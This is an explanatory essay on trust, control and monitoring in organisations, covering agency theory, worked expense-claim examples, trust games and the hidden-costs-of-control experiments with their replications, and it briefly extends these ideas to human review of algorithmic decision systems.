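# Monitoring and trust in organisations, and the supervision of algorithmic decision systems

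## What do trust, control and monitoring mean in an organisation?

In organisations, owners delegate tasks to managers, who delegate them to employees, and the people who delegate seldom see everything that happens next. They can rely on the other person to act well, or they can set rules, check what the person does and reward or punish the result. Most do some of both. Researchers in management, economics and psychology have long disagreed about whether trust makes control unnecessary, whether control damages trust, or whether each works better with the other in place. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) write in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations* that AI systems that automate tasks and make decisions have made these issues more prominent.

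A manager might let a new employee spend up to £500 of the firm's money on a client, for dinners, train fares and hotels, without asking first. The manager can read every expense claim, read one in ten, or read none and check only whether the clients stay. In economics, the manager is called the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the employee is called the agent, the party that carries it out.

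If the manager pays the claims unread, she may be acting on trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is a state of mind, and the risk comes only from acting on it. In the model, a person compares her trust with the risk she sees in the situation, and takes the risk if her trust is greater. So the same manager, with the same opinion of the same employee, may approve a £20 taxi fare unread but read the £480 hotel bill. Checking is therefore poor evidence of distrust. Good behaviour doesn't reliably show trust either, since two colleagues may cooperate only because a powerful boss would punish either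 of them for cheating.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the employee, and the manager can overestimate or underestimate it. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. With expenses, ability includes knowing what a reasonable client dinner costs, benevolence means caring whether his bills get the manager into trouble, and integrity means holding to principles she accepts, such as never charging the firm for a private meal. A person can be strong in one and weak in another, and ability in particular varies by task. The manager knows little about a new employee, so at first she relies on her general readiness to trust people. She can learn something about his integrity from references, but she can judge his benevolence towards her only as they work together.

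Control is a wider term than monitoring. It covers any arrangement that steers behaviour towards a goal, including rules, targets, rewards, sanctions and even shared norms. Monitoring is the part of control that gathers information on what someone does or produces. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, in *Trust and Control Interrelations* (2007), call it a critical element of formal control because it lets the parties find out whether anyone has departed from the agreed rules. The £500 limit is control without monitoring. Reading the claims is monitoring, and refusing to pay one is a sanction.

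### Kinds of control

Management scholars commonly sort controls by the stage of work they act on, a scheme they trace to Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). Input control, which Ouchi discussed as selection and training, comes before the work starts. Process control, or behaviour control, governs how people do the work, as when a manager requires two hotel quotes before any booking. Output control is based on results, such as monthly spending against sales. Informal control, which Ouchi calls clan control, works through shared values, as when colleagues would think badly of someone who billed the firm for a family dinner.

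In Ouchi's account, which of these a firm can use depends on whether it understands how the work produces its results and whether it can measure those results. In a tin-can plant, the engineers understand the process so well that someone watching the workers and machines can tell that the cans are being made properly without inspecting them. Nobody can write rules for being a good buyer at a fashion boutique, but the firm can judge buyers by their markdowns, stock turnover and profit margins. The Apollo moon programme could measure both the work and its results, and hundreds of ground controllers followed every step because even one failure was too serious to risk. A corporate research laboratory can measure neither, and decades may pass before the value of a discovery is clear, so it picks its scientists carefully and relies on professional training and ritual.

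Monitoring is mainly part of process and output control. Clan control needs much less of it, but Ouchi warns that evaluation in a clan is subtle and slow, so a group can go far wrong before anyone corrects it. The expense claims fall somewhere between the boutique and the laboratory, because a receipt shows what the employee spent but not whether the client came to dinner or whether the dinner did any good.

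### Why delegation is risky

A popular background text from the Nobel Prize (2016) traces the difficulty to two conditions that must occur together: a conflict of interests, and actions that nobody can observe perfectly. If the employee wanted exactly what the firm wants, the manager wouldn't need to check the receipts. If the manager attended every dinner, she could refuse to pay for the bad ones.

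Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, distinguishes two forms of the agency problem. Moral hazard is the risk that the agent does not put in the agreed effort and the principal cannot tell. Her example is a research scientist who works on a private project in company time, which management does not notice because the subject is too complex. Adverse selection is the risk that the agent has misrepresented his abilities, as when a scientist claims experience in a specialty that the employer cannot judge. Reading expense claims deals mostly with moral hazard.

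*Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985) compares two remedies available to the principal. She can buy information about the agent's behaviour, through accounts, reports or an extra layer of management, or she can pay for outcomes. Paying for outcomes gives the agent a reason to try but also makes his income depend on luck.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed the welfare lost when an owner cannot see an agent's effort. In one of his examples, the agent is a repairman whose effort increases how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner can see his effort, the best contract pays a flat wage for one unit of effort. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, pay has to rise with running time. The repairman then carries the risk of bad luck, his effort falls to half a unit, and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmstrom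 also proved that further information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, can make both parties better off.

This is the strongest theoretical case for monitoring, but the model assumes that the agent cares only about pay and effort, so being watched cannot offend him. Ouchi, writing in the same year, expected explicit monitoring to offend people's sense of autonomy and leave them merely compliant, so that they would need even closer supervision. Later researchers called the loss of voluntary effort the hidden costs of control.

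### Three separate questions

Much of the argument over trust and control comes from people using the same words to answer different questions. The review by Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, for example, covers three such questions. The "substitution" view, that low trust requires formal control and high trust allows less of it, is about how much checking people choose. It is supported by a study in which members of work teams who trusted each other monitored each other less. The "complementary" view, that clear rules and measures raise trust by giving people a track record to judge each other by, is about how control affects trust. The review also cites a finding that trust makes control mechanisms more effective, which is about how well control works. All three claims could be true of one office at the same time.

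We distinguish three questions about trust and control. The choice question is whether organisations that trust more choose to control less. The effect question is whether control raises or lowers trust. The interaction question is whether the benefit of one depends on the level of the other. The terms "substitutes" and "complements" have an exact meaning only for the interaction question.

If performance is a function P(T, C) of the level of trust T and the amount of control C, their interaction depends on the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²P/∂T∂C. Trust and control are substitutes if it is negative, meaning that more trust lowers the value of adding control, and complements if it is positive, meaning that more trust raises that value. The table gives invented figures for the expense office, where performance is the monthly value of the employee's client work minus wasted spending, before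 subtracting the cost of checking.

| | Low trust, little checking | Low trust, much checking | High trust, little checking | High trust, much checking | Gain from checking at low trust | Gain from checking at high trust | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Complements | 40 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 5 | 25 | +20 |

The last column is the cross-derivative in discrete form. Either row is plausible. Perhaps a well-trusted employee already spends sensibly, so the manager who reads his expense claims finds little to correct. Or an employee who trusts his manager may answer her questions frankly, so that both learn from his mistakes, while a suspicious employee hides them. Checking helps in both rows at both levels of trust, so trust and control can be substitutes without control doing harm.

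Now suppose that checking costs 10. In the substitutes row, the low-trust manager should check, since she gains 20, and the high-trust manager should not. In the complements row, the high-trust manager should check and the low-trust manager should not. A researcher who sees which managers check could therefore infer the right row, provided that managers know these gains, act on them and face the same costs. If the costs differ, the inference can fail. Suppose that, in the complements row, the high-trust manager's team is scattered abroad, so that checking costs 30, while the low-trust manager's team is down the corridor, where it costs 2. Only the low-trust manager then reads the claims. A researcher surveying such offices would find less checking where trust is higher and might well report substitution, although checking is worth five times as much to the high-trust manager.

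The effect question comes apart from the interaction question in a similar way. If control changes trust, the full effect of more control on performance is

dP/dC = ∂P/∂C + (∂P/∂T)(dT/dC).

The first term is the effect of checking when trust stays the same. The second is the effect checking has by changing trust. If heavy checking turns high trust into low trust, performance falls from 70 to 60 in the substitutes row and from 50 to 45 in the complements row. If it turns low trust into high trust, performance rises from 40 to 75 in both rows. We therefore cannot tell which row an office is in just from knowing whether checking damages or builds trust.

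A correlation between low trust and heavy checking does not show which came first. Distrust may lead managers to check more, checking may reduce trust, and each can reinforce the other. Mayer and colleagues recount an older suggestion that closely monitored employees may take the surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate by cheating when they can, and that a supervisor who expects this will keep watching. Partly for this reason, *Balancing trust and control in organizations* (Jagd, 2010) argues against treating the balance between trust and control as something a manager settles once.

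The letter T can also refer to two different kinds of trust. The choice question is usually about the manager's trust in the employee, while the effect question may be about the employee's trust in the manager, and control can raise one while lowering the other. Control could also either raise or lower the manager's own trust. A record of clean claims gives her grounds to trust the employee, but Mayer and colleagues point out that under strong control she may attribute his good conduct to the controls and learn little about him.

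### When software decides

Suppose the firm now installs software that reads every claim, approves most and rejects the rest. Software that makes or recommends decisions, with or without machine learning, is an algorithmic decision system. Someone in finance, the reviewer, looks over its decisions and can reverse them. Instead of a manager and her employee, there is now a chain of four parties: the organisation, the reviewer, the algorithm and the worker.

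Organisations have long had chains of delegation. Eisenhardt quotes the economists Jensen and Meckling as saying that agency relationships exist at every level of management, and the manager who read the claims was herself an agent of the firm's owners. Now one link in the chain is no longer a person, and the word "trust" fits that link less easily. Mayer and colleagues reserve the word for a party that seems to act with a will of its own. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lumineau and colleagues use the word more loosely, and write of trust in the people or algorithms that process the information on which controls depend.

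It is easy to confuse the algorithm's monitoring of the worker with the reviewer's monitoring of the algorithm. The first is part of algorithmic management, the use of algorithmic systems to direct, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. The organisation also has to decide whether to check the reviewer, who may be approving the software's decisions without reading them. There can be a great deal of monitoring at one link in this chain and none at the next. For example, the software can check every taxi receipt in the firm while nobody counts how many honest claims it rejects.

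## How much checking can trust replace?

### When a single check pays

Reading an expense claim costs the manager some time, and it saves the firm money only if the claim is faulty and she spots the fault. So checking one claim pays when

q × d × L > c,

where q is the probability of a fault, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss she avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of the check.

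Suppose that reading a claim takes £3 of her time, that she catches four faults in five, and that she can refuse a faulty claim in full. Reading a £20 taxi receipt is then worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 18.75%, which is 3 divided by 0.8 × 20. The threshold for a £480 hotel bill is about 0.8%. If she thinks one claim in twenty is faulty, she should read the hotel bill and pay the taxi fare without reading the receipt.

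A manager who trusts the employee more expects fewer faults, and so a lower q, which means she expects to gain less from each check. For the taxi receipt, the expected gain before costs is £3.20 if q is 20% and 80p if q is 5%. If her trust is justified, trust and checking are therefore substitutes here.

The number of checks that trust can replace depends mostly on how large L is compared with c. Trust soon removes the need to check small claims, but it may never do so for large ones. If a space mission's failure would cost a billion dollars and a $10,000 inspection catches half of all faults, the inspection pays for itself unless the probability of a fault is below one in 50,000. Hardly any engineer has a track record long enough to establish a probability that low. Trust in an employee's integrity also does not prevent honest mistakes, such as using the wrong exchange rate.

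The rule depends on the true q, but the manager has only an estimate. It also treats q as fixed, when q may depend on what she does. An employee who realises that she never reads taxi receipts may start to pad them. If q rises from 5% to 50%, each unread £20 fare costs the firm £10 on average instead of £1. Checking can also raise q, because an employee who resents it may take less care. So she needs a way to check less without making it easy for a dishonest employee to cheat.

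### Trust as a habit of checking less

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, study trust and monitoring in a repeated game. In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets a "sucker's payoff" S. Most game theorists assume players learn for free what their partner did. Here a player has to pay a monitoring cost ε to find out, much as an online buyer has to spend time checking whether the goods are genuine.

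A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies her partner's last move, so she incurs the checking cost ε in every round. Perret and colleagues' trusting player starts in the same way, but she keeps count of her partner's cooperative moves minus his defections. Once the count reaches a threshold θ, she cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat and checks every round for the rest of the game. The researchers also include an exploiter designed to beat her, who cooperates until the count reaches θ and then defects in every round.

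Take a game of 100 rounds with θ = 10 and p = 0.1. With an honest partner, the trusting player makes 10 checks before the threshold and about 9 in the remaining 90 rounds. That is 19 checks instead of 100. With the exploiter, she cooperates while he defects until a check happens to catch him, and the expected number of such rounds is

(1 − (1 − p)^(100 − θ)) / p = (1 − 0.9^90) / 0.1 ≈ 10.

The exploiter therefore gets about 10 free defections, counting the one that she catches, since she has already cooperated in that round.

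Whether trusting a partner after ten good rounds beats constant checking depends on how many partners are exploiters. Suppose each check lowers her payoff by 0.25 and each exploited round lowers it by 1. With an honest partner, trust saves her 81 checks, worth about 20. With an exploiter, she is exploited in nine more rounds than she would be under tit-for-tat, which also loses the first one. She makes about nine fewer checks, so her net loss is a little under 7. On these numbers, trust does better unless more than three-quarters of partners are exploiters.

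That result is very lenient, but it depends on every round having the same stakes. An employee who claims taxi fares honestly for a year and then submits one enormous false invoice needs only that invoice to go undetected. The obvious remedy is to combine the two rules, letting p fall for small claims but still reading every claim with a large L.

Perret and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players, who tended to copy higher earners, to see which strategies would spread. The trusting player and the exploiter competed with tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. In the main simulations, games lasted 50 rounds on average, with θ = 3 and p = 0.25.

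Trust helped most in the prisoner's dilemma, where T is above 1 and S is below 0, so that a player gains by defecting whatever the partner does. The trusting strategy was the most successful at intermediate monitoring costs. Adding it and the strategy that exploits it to the population increased cooperation at every monitoring cost the researchers tried. Han, Perret and Powers, in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), had found in an earlier version of the model that trust did best in long interactions of intermediate importance. This fits the rule for a single check, because checking is hardly worthwhile when very little is at stake, and there is hardly any reason to stop checking when a great deal is.

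Trust added little in the stag hunt, a coordination game in which T is below 1. A player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, and the only danger is cooperating alone. Tit-for-tat players help cooperation get started, and then unconditional cooperators do well because they never give up any payoff to check. The trusting strategy was still fairly common, but the populations would have cooperated about as much without it.

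This changes when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates and cooperation breaks down. A trusting player who isn't checking misses the accident, and both keep cooperating. With occasional errors, trust increased cooperation even in the stag hunt, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helped most when players erred in about 2% to 3% of their moves. A manager who reads every claim and reacts harshly to every wrong date may do worse than one who reads a few.

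Perret and colleagues also tried a much more trusting player, who checked only 4% of rounds after the threshold instead of 25%. Cooperation went up in the stag hunt and down in the prisoner's dilemma. So where cheating is tempting, being able to trust is valuable, but players can't cut their checks that far.

The model includes no way to regain lost trust, and the researchers fixed θ and p instead of letting them evolve. Perret and colleagues also define trust as reduced monitoring. This makes trust measurable in both people and software, but it means that more trust implies less checking by definition. Their simulations are therefore evidence about when checking less is worthwhile, but they don't show whether people with trusting attitudes check less. The researchers do mention an experiment in which people monitored less once they had to pay for information, and less in later rounds than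 in early ones, much like the trusting player.

### What a check teaches

The trusting player takes ten good rounds as a reason to check less. Whether she should depends on whether her partner knew she was checking.

Suppose the manager is 60% confident that a new employee is trustworthy. Trustworthy employees submit correct claims 95% of the time when they think nobody will read them, and others do so 50% of the time. When they know she will read the claim, both kinds get it right 95% of the time.

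Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Her odds that the employee is trustworthy start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each correct claim multiplies them by the probability of a correct claim from a trustworthy employee divided by the probability of one from an untrustworthy employee. If the employee doesn't know that she is reading, that ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. Five correct claims then multiply the odds by 1.9^5, or about 25, which brings them to roughly 37 to 1 and raises her trust from 60% to about 97%. If she announced the checks, the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so her trust stays at 60% however many correct claims she reads.

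The same holds for faulty claims. If she finds one that the employee thought nobody would read, her trust in the employee falls from 60% to about 13%. A faulty claim under announced monitoring should not change her trust, because on these assumptions both kinds of employee make mistakes equally often when they know she is looking.

Most real checking falls between these cases. The employee knows that the manager checks some claims but cannot tell which. If the chance of being checked leads an untrustworthy employee to make correct claims, say, 80% of the time instead of 50%, five correct claims raise the manager's trust to about 78%.

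| How the manager sees the claims | Correct claims from a trustworthy employee | Correct claims from another employee | Trust after five correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the employee's knowledge | 95% | 50% | 97% |
| At random, with the employee aware that she might look | 95% | 80% | 78% |
| After announcing it | 95% | 95% | 60% |

She can use these numbers in the rule for a single check. At 60% trust, she should expect 23% of unwatched claims to be faulty, so she should read a £20 taxi receipt, which gains her £3.68 on average and costs £3. After five correct claims that she read without the employee's knowledge, the expected fault rate is about 6% and the gain is about £1, so she can stop. After five announced checks, the expected fault rate for unwatched claims is still 23%. Announced checks can prevent faults while they last, but they give her no grounds for ending them.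 The hotel bill is worth reading in every case.

The exploiter in the repeated game takes advantage of this. He knows that his partner is checking during the first ten rounds, so he passes all ten checks and she learns nothing that distinguishes him from an honest partner. The occasional random checks afterwards do reveal the difference. With p = 0.1, they catch about nine exploiters in ten within 22 rounds of the first defection.

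### Who gets the credit for good conduct?

Supervisors may trust subordinates less when they have monitored them more. In a classic 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, participants played a supervisor with two fictitious subordinates who did similar tasks and produced similar results. The supervisor had monitored one of them more than the other. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) reports that participants placed more trust in the one they had monitored less.

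This is roughly what the Bayesian example recommends. The less monitored subordinate had done good work with nobody looking, while the other might have done good work only because he was monitored. But the difference did not come from anything the subordinates had chosen to do. A supervisor who happens to start by watching one employee closely could end up with less reason to trust him than to trust his colleague, and so a reason to keep watching him.

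Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found something similar with contracts in 2002. In their four-round game, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, the first player could keep $8 or hand it to the second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money evenly, $12 each, or keep $20 and leave the first player $4. The researchers told some participants that the second player had chosen a binding contract, then told them after two rounds that he had rejected it. Other participants played without contracts throughout.

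With the contract in place, everyone handed over the money. Once the contract was gone, only about 40% did. Among those who never had a contract, about 86% handed it over at the start, and there was no such drop in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that binding contracts had kept people from seeing cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness.

That explanation covers only part of the fall. If people had learned nothing from two rounds of compulsory good behaviour, they should have entered the third round about as trusting as strangers, at around 86%. Trust fell far below that, most likely because they were told that the other player had turned down a contract he had previously accepted, and they may reasonably wonder why he did. The experiment is also about contracts, and only indirectly about monitoring.

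Schweitzer and colleagues' own experiments suggest the opposite. In the first, 80 pairs played a repeated investment game in which one player, the trustor, could pass points to the other, the trustee. The points passed were quadrupled, and the trustee decided how many to return. The trustor saw what the trustee had done only in some rounds. For about half the pairs, both players knew in advance which rounds those would be.

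The trustees returned more than the trustor had passed in 88% of the rounds announced in advance as monitored, but in only 35% of those announced as unmonitored. The trustors hardly adjusted. They passed points in 94% of the announced monitored rounds and 83% of the announced unmonitored ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, the trustors made no profit in the announced unmonitored rounds.

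In a second experiment, in Singapore, trustors either kept $6 or passed it on, and they lost about half of what they passed in unmonitored rounds. Each time a trustor saw the trustee comply in a monitored round, the trustor became about 4 percentage points more likely to pass money in an unmonitored round. Some trustors had to predict the trustee's choice before each round and received a small payment for correct answers, but they still erred in 45% of the unmonitored rounds, mostly by expecting too much of the trustee. In a third experiment, some trustors could watch how trustees in other pairs behaved when unmonitored, but this did not correct their excessive expectations either.

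People sometimes give monitoring too much credit and sometimes too little. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that which mistake they make depends on what they notice. In Strickland's experiment, the amount of monitoring was the one obvious difference between two equally productive employees. In Malhotra and Murnighan's, the contract visibly forced people to cooperate. In Schweitzer and colleagues' own games, the trustors had no information about unmonitored rounds, so they relied on what they had seen. This is a plausible conjecture, but Schweitzer and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments also imposed the monitoring from outside, whereas a manager who chooses to monitor may think harder about why the employee is behaving well.

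A supervisor will go on checking people who don't need it if she credits all their good behaviour to the monitoring, and may stop checking people who do need it if she credits it all to their character. Unannounced checks reduce both risks, because the behaviour she sees is then a fair sample of the behaviour she doesn't. In Schweitzer and colleagues' first experiment, trustees cooperated about as often overall whether or not they knew which rounds the trustor would see, so unannounced checks did not make behaviour worse.

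### Do trusting organisations control less?

This leaves open whether people who trust more check less. Alge, Ballinger and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Dependence and Trust on The Decision to Electronically Monitor*, tested this directly with 90 students, each of whom managed a "virtual team". Two accomplices of the experimenters posed as team members who were to find share prices online and send them in. By controlling what the manager received, the experimenters could make her trust in a team member's reliability high or low.

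Before each round, the manager could pay to monitor each team member. A chart of the person's web use cost 50 cents, a list of every site visited cost 75 cents, and a live view of the screen cost a dollar. Managers bought more detailed monitoring when their trust was low. They also did so when they depended heavily on the team members for the data. The rule for a single check would predict this second result, because more dependence means a larger L.

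Because the experimenters set the level of trust themselves, the study shows that low trust caused more monitoring, and this is better evidence than a survey could give. One result fits the model of Perret and colleagues less well. Managers tended to monitor more as the rounds went by, although the increase was smaller when trust was high. There were only three rounds, which may be too few for managers to relax their monitoring.

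The largest body of evidence from real firms is on delegation. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, start from a model in which a chief executive can solve a plant's problems herself or train the plant manager to solve them. Her time is limited, and every problem he passes up uses some of it. She delegates more when she is more confident that he will act correctly and won't, for instance, take a bribe to buy overpriced equipment. Delegation also lets the firm grow. If plant managers handle 90% of problems instead of 80%, they refer half as many upwards, and she can run twice as many plants.

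To test this, the researchers interviewed plant managers at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 12 countries. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, a larger version of the £500 expense limit, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They measured trust by the share of people in the headquarters' region who told the World Values Survey that "most people can be trusted".

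Firms based in more trusting regions delegated more. A one standard deviation rise in regional trust (12 percentage points) was associated with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in delegation, or 0.07 after the researchers controlled for country, industry, firm size, workers' education and many other factors. They call the association large, which seems overstated, because even the gap in trust between the lowest region in the data (Assam, India) and the highest (Norrland, Sweden) corresponds to only 0.37 standard deviations in delegation.

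Local laws and wealth probably don't fully explain the association between trust and delegation. Multinationals take their home country's level of delegation abroad, so a Swedish firm's plant in California would typically have more autonomy than a French firm's plant there. Plants also have more autonomy when people in the parent firm's country have more trust in people from the plant's country. This holds even when the researchers use only the part of that trust predicted by the two countries' religious similarity, which no firm's organisation could have caused. Religious similarity might still encourage delegation in other ways, such as by helping the two sides understand each other.

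Bloom and colleagues also compared plants where the chief executive worked on site with plants where she worked elsewhere. The estimated effect of trust was more than three times as large when she worked elsewhere, and it was statistically significant only in those plants. They suggest that trust matters less when she can easily see what is going on. Under the rule, if c is close to zero, checking is worthwhile at almost any level of trust, so her opinion of the plant manager makes little difference to what she does. Judging by the standard errors, though, the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

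Delegating decisions also doesn't necessarily reduce monitoring. A headquarters that lets a plant manager choose whom to hire may still read his staffing figures every week, perhaps more carefully than before. Bloom and colleagues measured who makes decisions, not how closely anyone looks at the results. Their evidence supports the view that trusting firms require fewer approvals. The better evidence on whether trust also reduces monitoring is still a study of 90 students with a few dollars to spend.

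## Why can monitoring make people less cooperative?

Agency theory predicts that people work harder when they know someone is checking, and many do. Others do less than they would have if left alone, and in some experiments so many did this that imposing control left the principal worse off.

### Discipline and crowding out

In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, Dickinson and Villeval (2004) built a game whose standard prediction is easy to calculate. An agent earns 100 points for a task unless the principal audits him and finds that he produced less than the target of 75. In that case he gets 60 points, or 20 if he produced less than 40. Producing 40 costs him nothing, and reaching 75 costs about 20 points on average.

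If the principal audits with probability m, an agent who stops at 40 saves 20 points and loses 40m on average. He should therefore reach the target when

40m ≥ 20,

which means when she audits at least half the time. If she never audits, he has no reason to produce anything. More monitoring sometimes makes no difference to this agent, but it never makes him work less.

Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argued that monitoring can reduce effort when the two parties have a "psychological contract", an unwritten understanding about how they will treat each other. The person being monitored then takes closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and works less hard. Frey called this the crowding-out effect and contrasted it with the disciplining effect in agency theory, where monitoring increases effort. He expected crowding out to dominate in personal relationships and discipline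 to dominate in abstract ones, such as those in a competitive market. On this view, a shopkeeper who starts counting the till in front of an assistant of twenty years is more likely to reduce effort than a head office that audits a hundred branches.

Frey and Harry Barkema found some support for this in a survey of managers. According to Dickinson and Villeval, managers worked fewer hours when a chief executive monitored them more closely, and more hours when a parent company did so impersonally. But hours are a poor measure of effort, and the survey measured monitoring by how regular, specific and formal the managers' evaluations were. A chief executive might also evaluate a manager more often because the manager works fewer hours, a possibility that experiments can rule out.

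### Falk and Kosfeld's experiment

The best-known experiment is by Falk and Kosfeld, who first described it in *Distrust* (2004) and published it in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent has 120 points and chooses a number, x, to give to a principal who has none. Each point he gives is worth two to her, so he ends with 120 − x and she ends with 2x. If he gives 40, they have 80 each.

Before the agent decides how much to give, the principal can leave him free to give any amount or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. The players are anonymous and play once. A selfish agent gives nothing if he is free and exactly the minimum if he is not. A fair-minded agent who planned to give 40 can still give 40. So on the usual assumptions the principal should always impose the minimum, since it can only help her.

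Each agent stated what he would give with and without control before he learned the principal's choice, so the researchers could see how each person reacted to control. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) report in *Hidden Costs of Control* that 140 participants took part in the version with a minimum of 5, 144 in the version with a minimum of 10 and 134 in the version with a minimum of 20. Half of them were agents.

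With a minimum of 5, agents gave 25.1 points on average when they were free to choose any amount and 12.2 when the principal imposed the minimum, which cut her income by about half. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, imposing it made no statistically significant difference.

Individual agents reacted very differently to control. When the minimum was 5, 64% of agents gave less under control, 20% gave more and 16% gave the same. Those who gave less cut their transfers from 32 points to 10. When the minimum was 10, 57% gave less, 25% gave more and 18% gave the same. Most principals seem to have expected control to reduce transfers, because only 26% imposed the minimum of 5 and 29% the minimum of 10. About half imposed the minimum of 20.

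In another version, every agent had to give at least 10 and the principal had no say, and the negative effect disappeared. Agents apparently resented the principal's decision to restrict them rather than the restriction itself. In a further version, the principal also paid the agent a wage, and agents repaid higher wages less generously when she controlled them.

The most famous evidence that monitoring backfires is about minimum requirements, which, like the £500 expense limit, control people without monitoring them. This evidence applies to monitoring only if people resent a manager who reads their expense claims for the same reasons that they resent one who sets a spending limit.

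### When control pays anyway

Suppose that a minimum of 10 raises selfish agents' transfers from 0 to 10 and lowers control-averse agents' transfers from 25 to 15. If a share s of agents is selfish, control changes the average transfer by

10s − 10(1 − s) = 20s − 10.

Control raises the average only if more than half the agents are selfish. If 70% are, it raises the average by 4 points, even though the other 30% give 10 points less than they would have without control. Researchers often report both effects in the same experiment, and readers can easily mistake the drop among some agents for a claim that control fails.

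More generally, if control raises a selfish agent's transfer by g and lowers a control-averse agent's transfer by d, it pays when

s > d / (g + d).

With a minimum of 5, g is 5. If control-averse agents still drop from 25 to 15, more than two-thirds of agents must be selfish for control to be worthwhile. With a minimum of 20, g is 20 and control-averse agents can drop only from 25 to 20, so just over one-fifth is enough. A strict minimum gets more out of selfish agents and leaves control-averse ones less room to retaliate. This is probably why the minimum of 20 did no significant damage in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment.

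Strict control looks safer in this game than it would in most jobs, because the agent can withhold only one thing. A firm can make its staff clock in by nine, but it can't stop them from being less helpful once they are there.

### Does the result hold up?

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 with four new samples of students, 476 people in all. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to cancel the gain from control. The table gives the results for three of these samples, from the 2010 paper by Ploner and colleagues. It also includes a sample of 228 students who received a flat €10 whatever they chose. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

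| Sample | Minimum | Average when free | Average under control | Change | Agents who gave less under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld's students | 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −12.9 | 64% |
| | 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 | 57% |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 5 | 16.7 | 13.8 | −2.8 | 40% |
| | 10 | 13.8 | 14.7 | +0.8 | 28% |
| Trento, mostly business and economics | 5 | 11.2 | 12.1 | +0.9 | 29% |
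| | 10 | 9.5 | 12.5 | +3.0 | 23% |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 5 | 20.5 | 15.5 | −5.0 | 41% |
| | 10 | 16.0 | 13.8 | −2.2 | 45% |
| Jena, flat fee | 5 | 21.4 | 16.8 | −4.6 | 44% |
| | 10 | 27.8 | 20.6 | −7.2 | 46% |

In the new samples where participants played for money, one of the six comparisons showed a significant loss from control (business and economics students in Jena, with a minimum of 5) and one showed a significant gain (Trento, with a minimum of 10).

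Some of the difference between studies may be chance. Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*, discuss another attempted replication, by Petra Hagemann, which found no significant effect of control. The fall in her experiment was 5.3 points, almost the same as the 5.5 that Falk and Kosfeld found in the equivalent version, but she had 30 agents in each treatment and they had 72. Her result is therefore hardly evidence against theirs. However, Hagemann also found that free agents gave more when the instructions mentioned the principal's power to "force" them, which suggests that wording can produce some of the effect.

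Chance can't easily explain why agents in Jena and Trento gave so much less than agents in Zurich when they were free. Referees suggested to Ploner and colleagues that students in the former East Germany might be more used to authority than students in Zurich. If so, students in Trento should have minded control more than those in Jena, because Italy scores higher than East Germany on the survey measure of "self-expression" the referees had in mind, but they minded it less. Ploner and colleagues concluded that the original result came from the characteristics of Falk and Kosfeld's participants, but couldn't say which ones.

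In the table, control lowered the average in all seven rows where free agents gave about 16 points or more, and raised it in the three rows where they gave less than 14. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a sample that happens to be generous when free will also show a larger fall. But the example with selfish and control-averse agents also predicts this pattern, because generous people have more to withdraw, and a minimum adds little where few people would have given less than that.

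The same reasoning may explain the flat-fee results. When generosity cost them nothing, agents offered more, and they cut their offers more when the principal controlled them. The students also read five descriptions of workplaces and rated how motivated they would be in each. Like Falk and Kosfeld's participants, they reported lower motivation where the boss used controls or explicit incentives than where she trusted them. Even the Trento students reported lower motivation in four of the five cases, although control had raised their transfers in the game. People who say in a survey that monitoring would put them off may therefore overstate how much it would change their behaviour when their own money is involved.

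### What does control tell the agent?

An agent who planned to give 32 points could still do so after the principal asked for at least 5. His payoffs had not changed, so if he gave less, he must have been reacting to what her decision meant or to the feeling of losing some freedom. There are several explanations, and they make different predictions about where control will do harm.

Falk and Kosfeld's own explanation is that control signals distrust. The agent sees that the principal expects him to behave badly, so he feels less obliged to behave well. If that is right, control should do harm only when the principal chose to impose it, and the most harm when the agent expected her to trust him.

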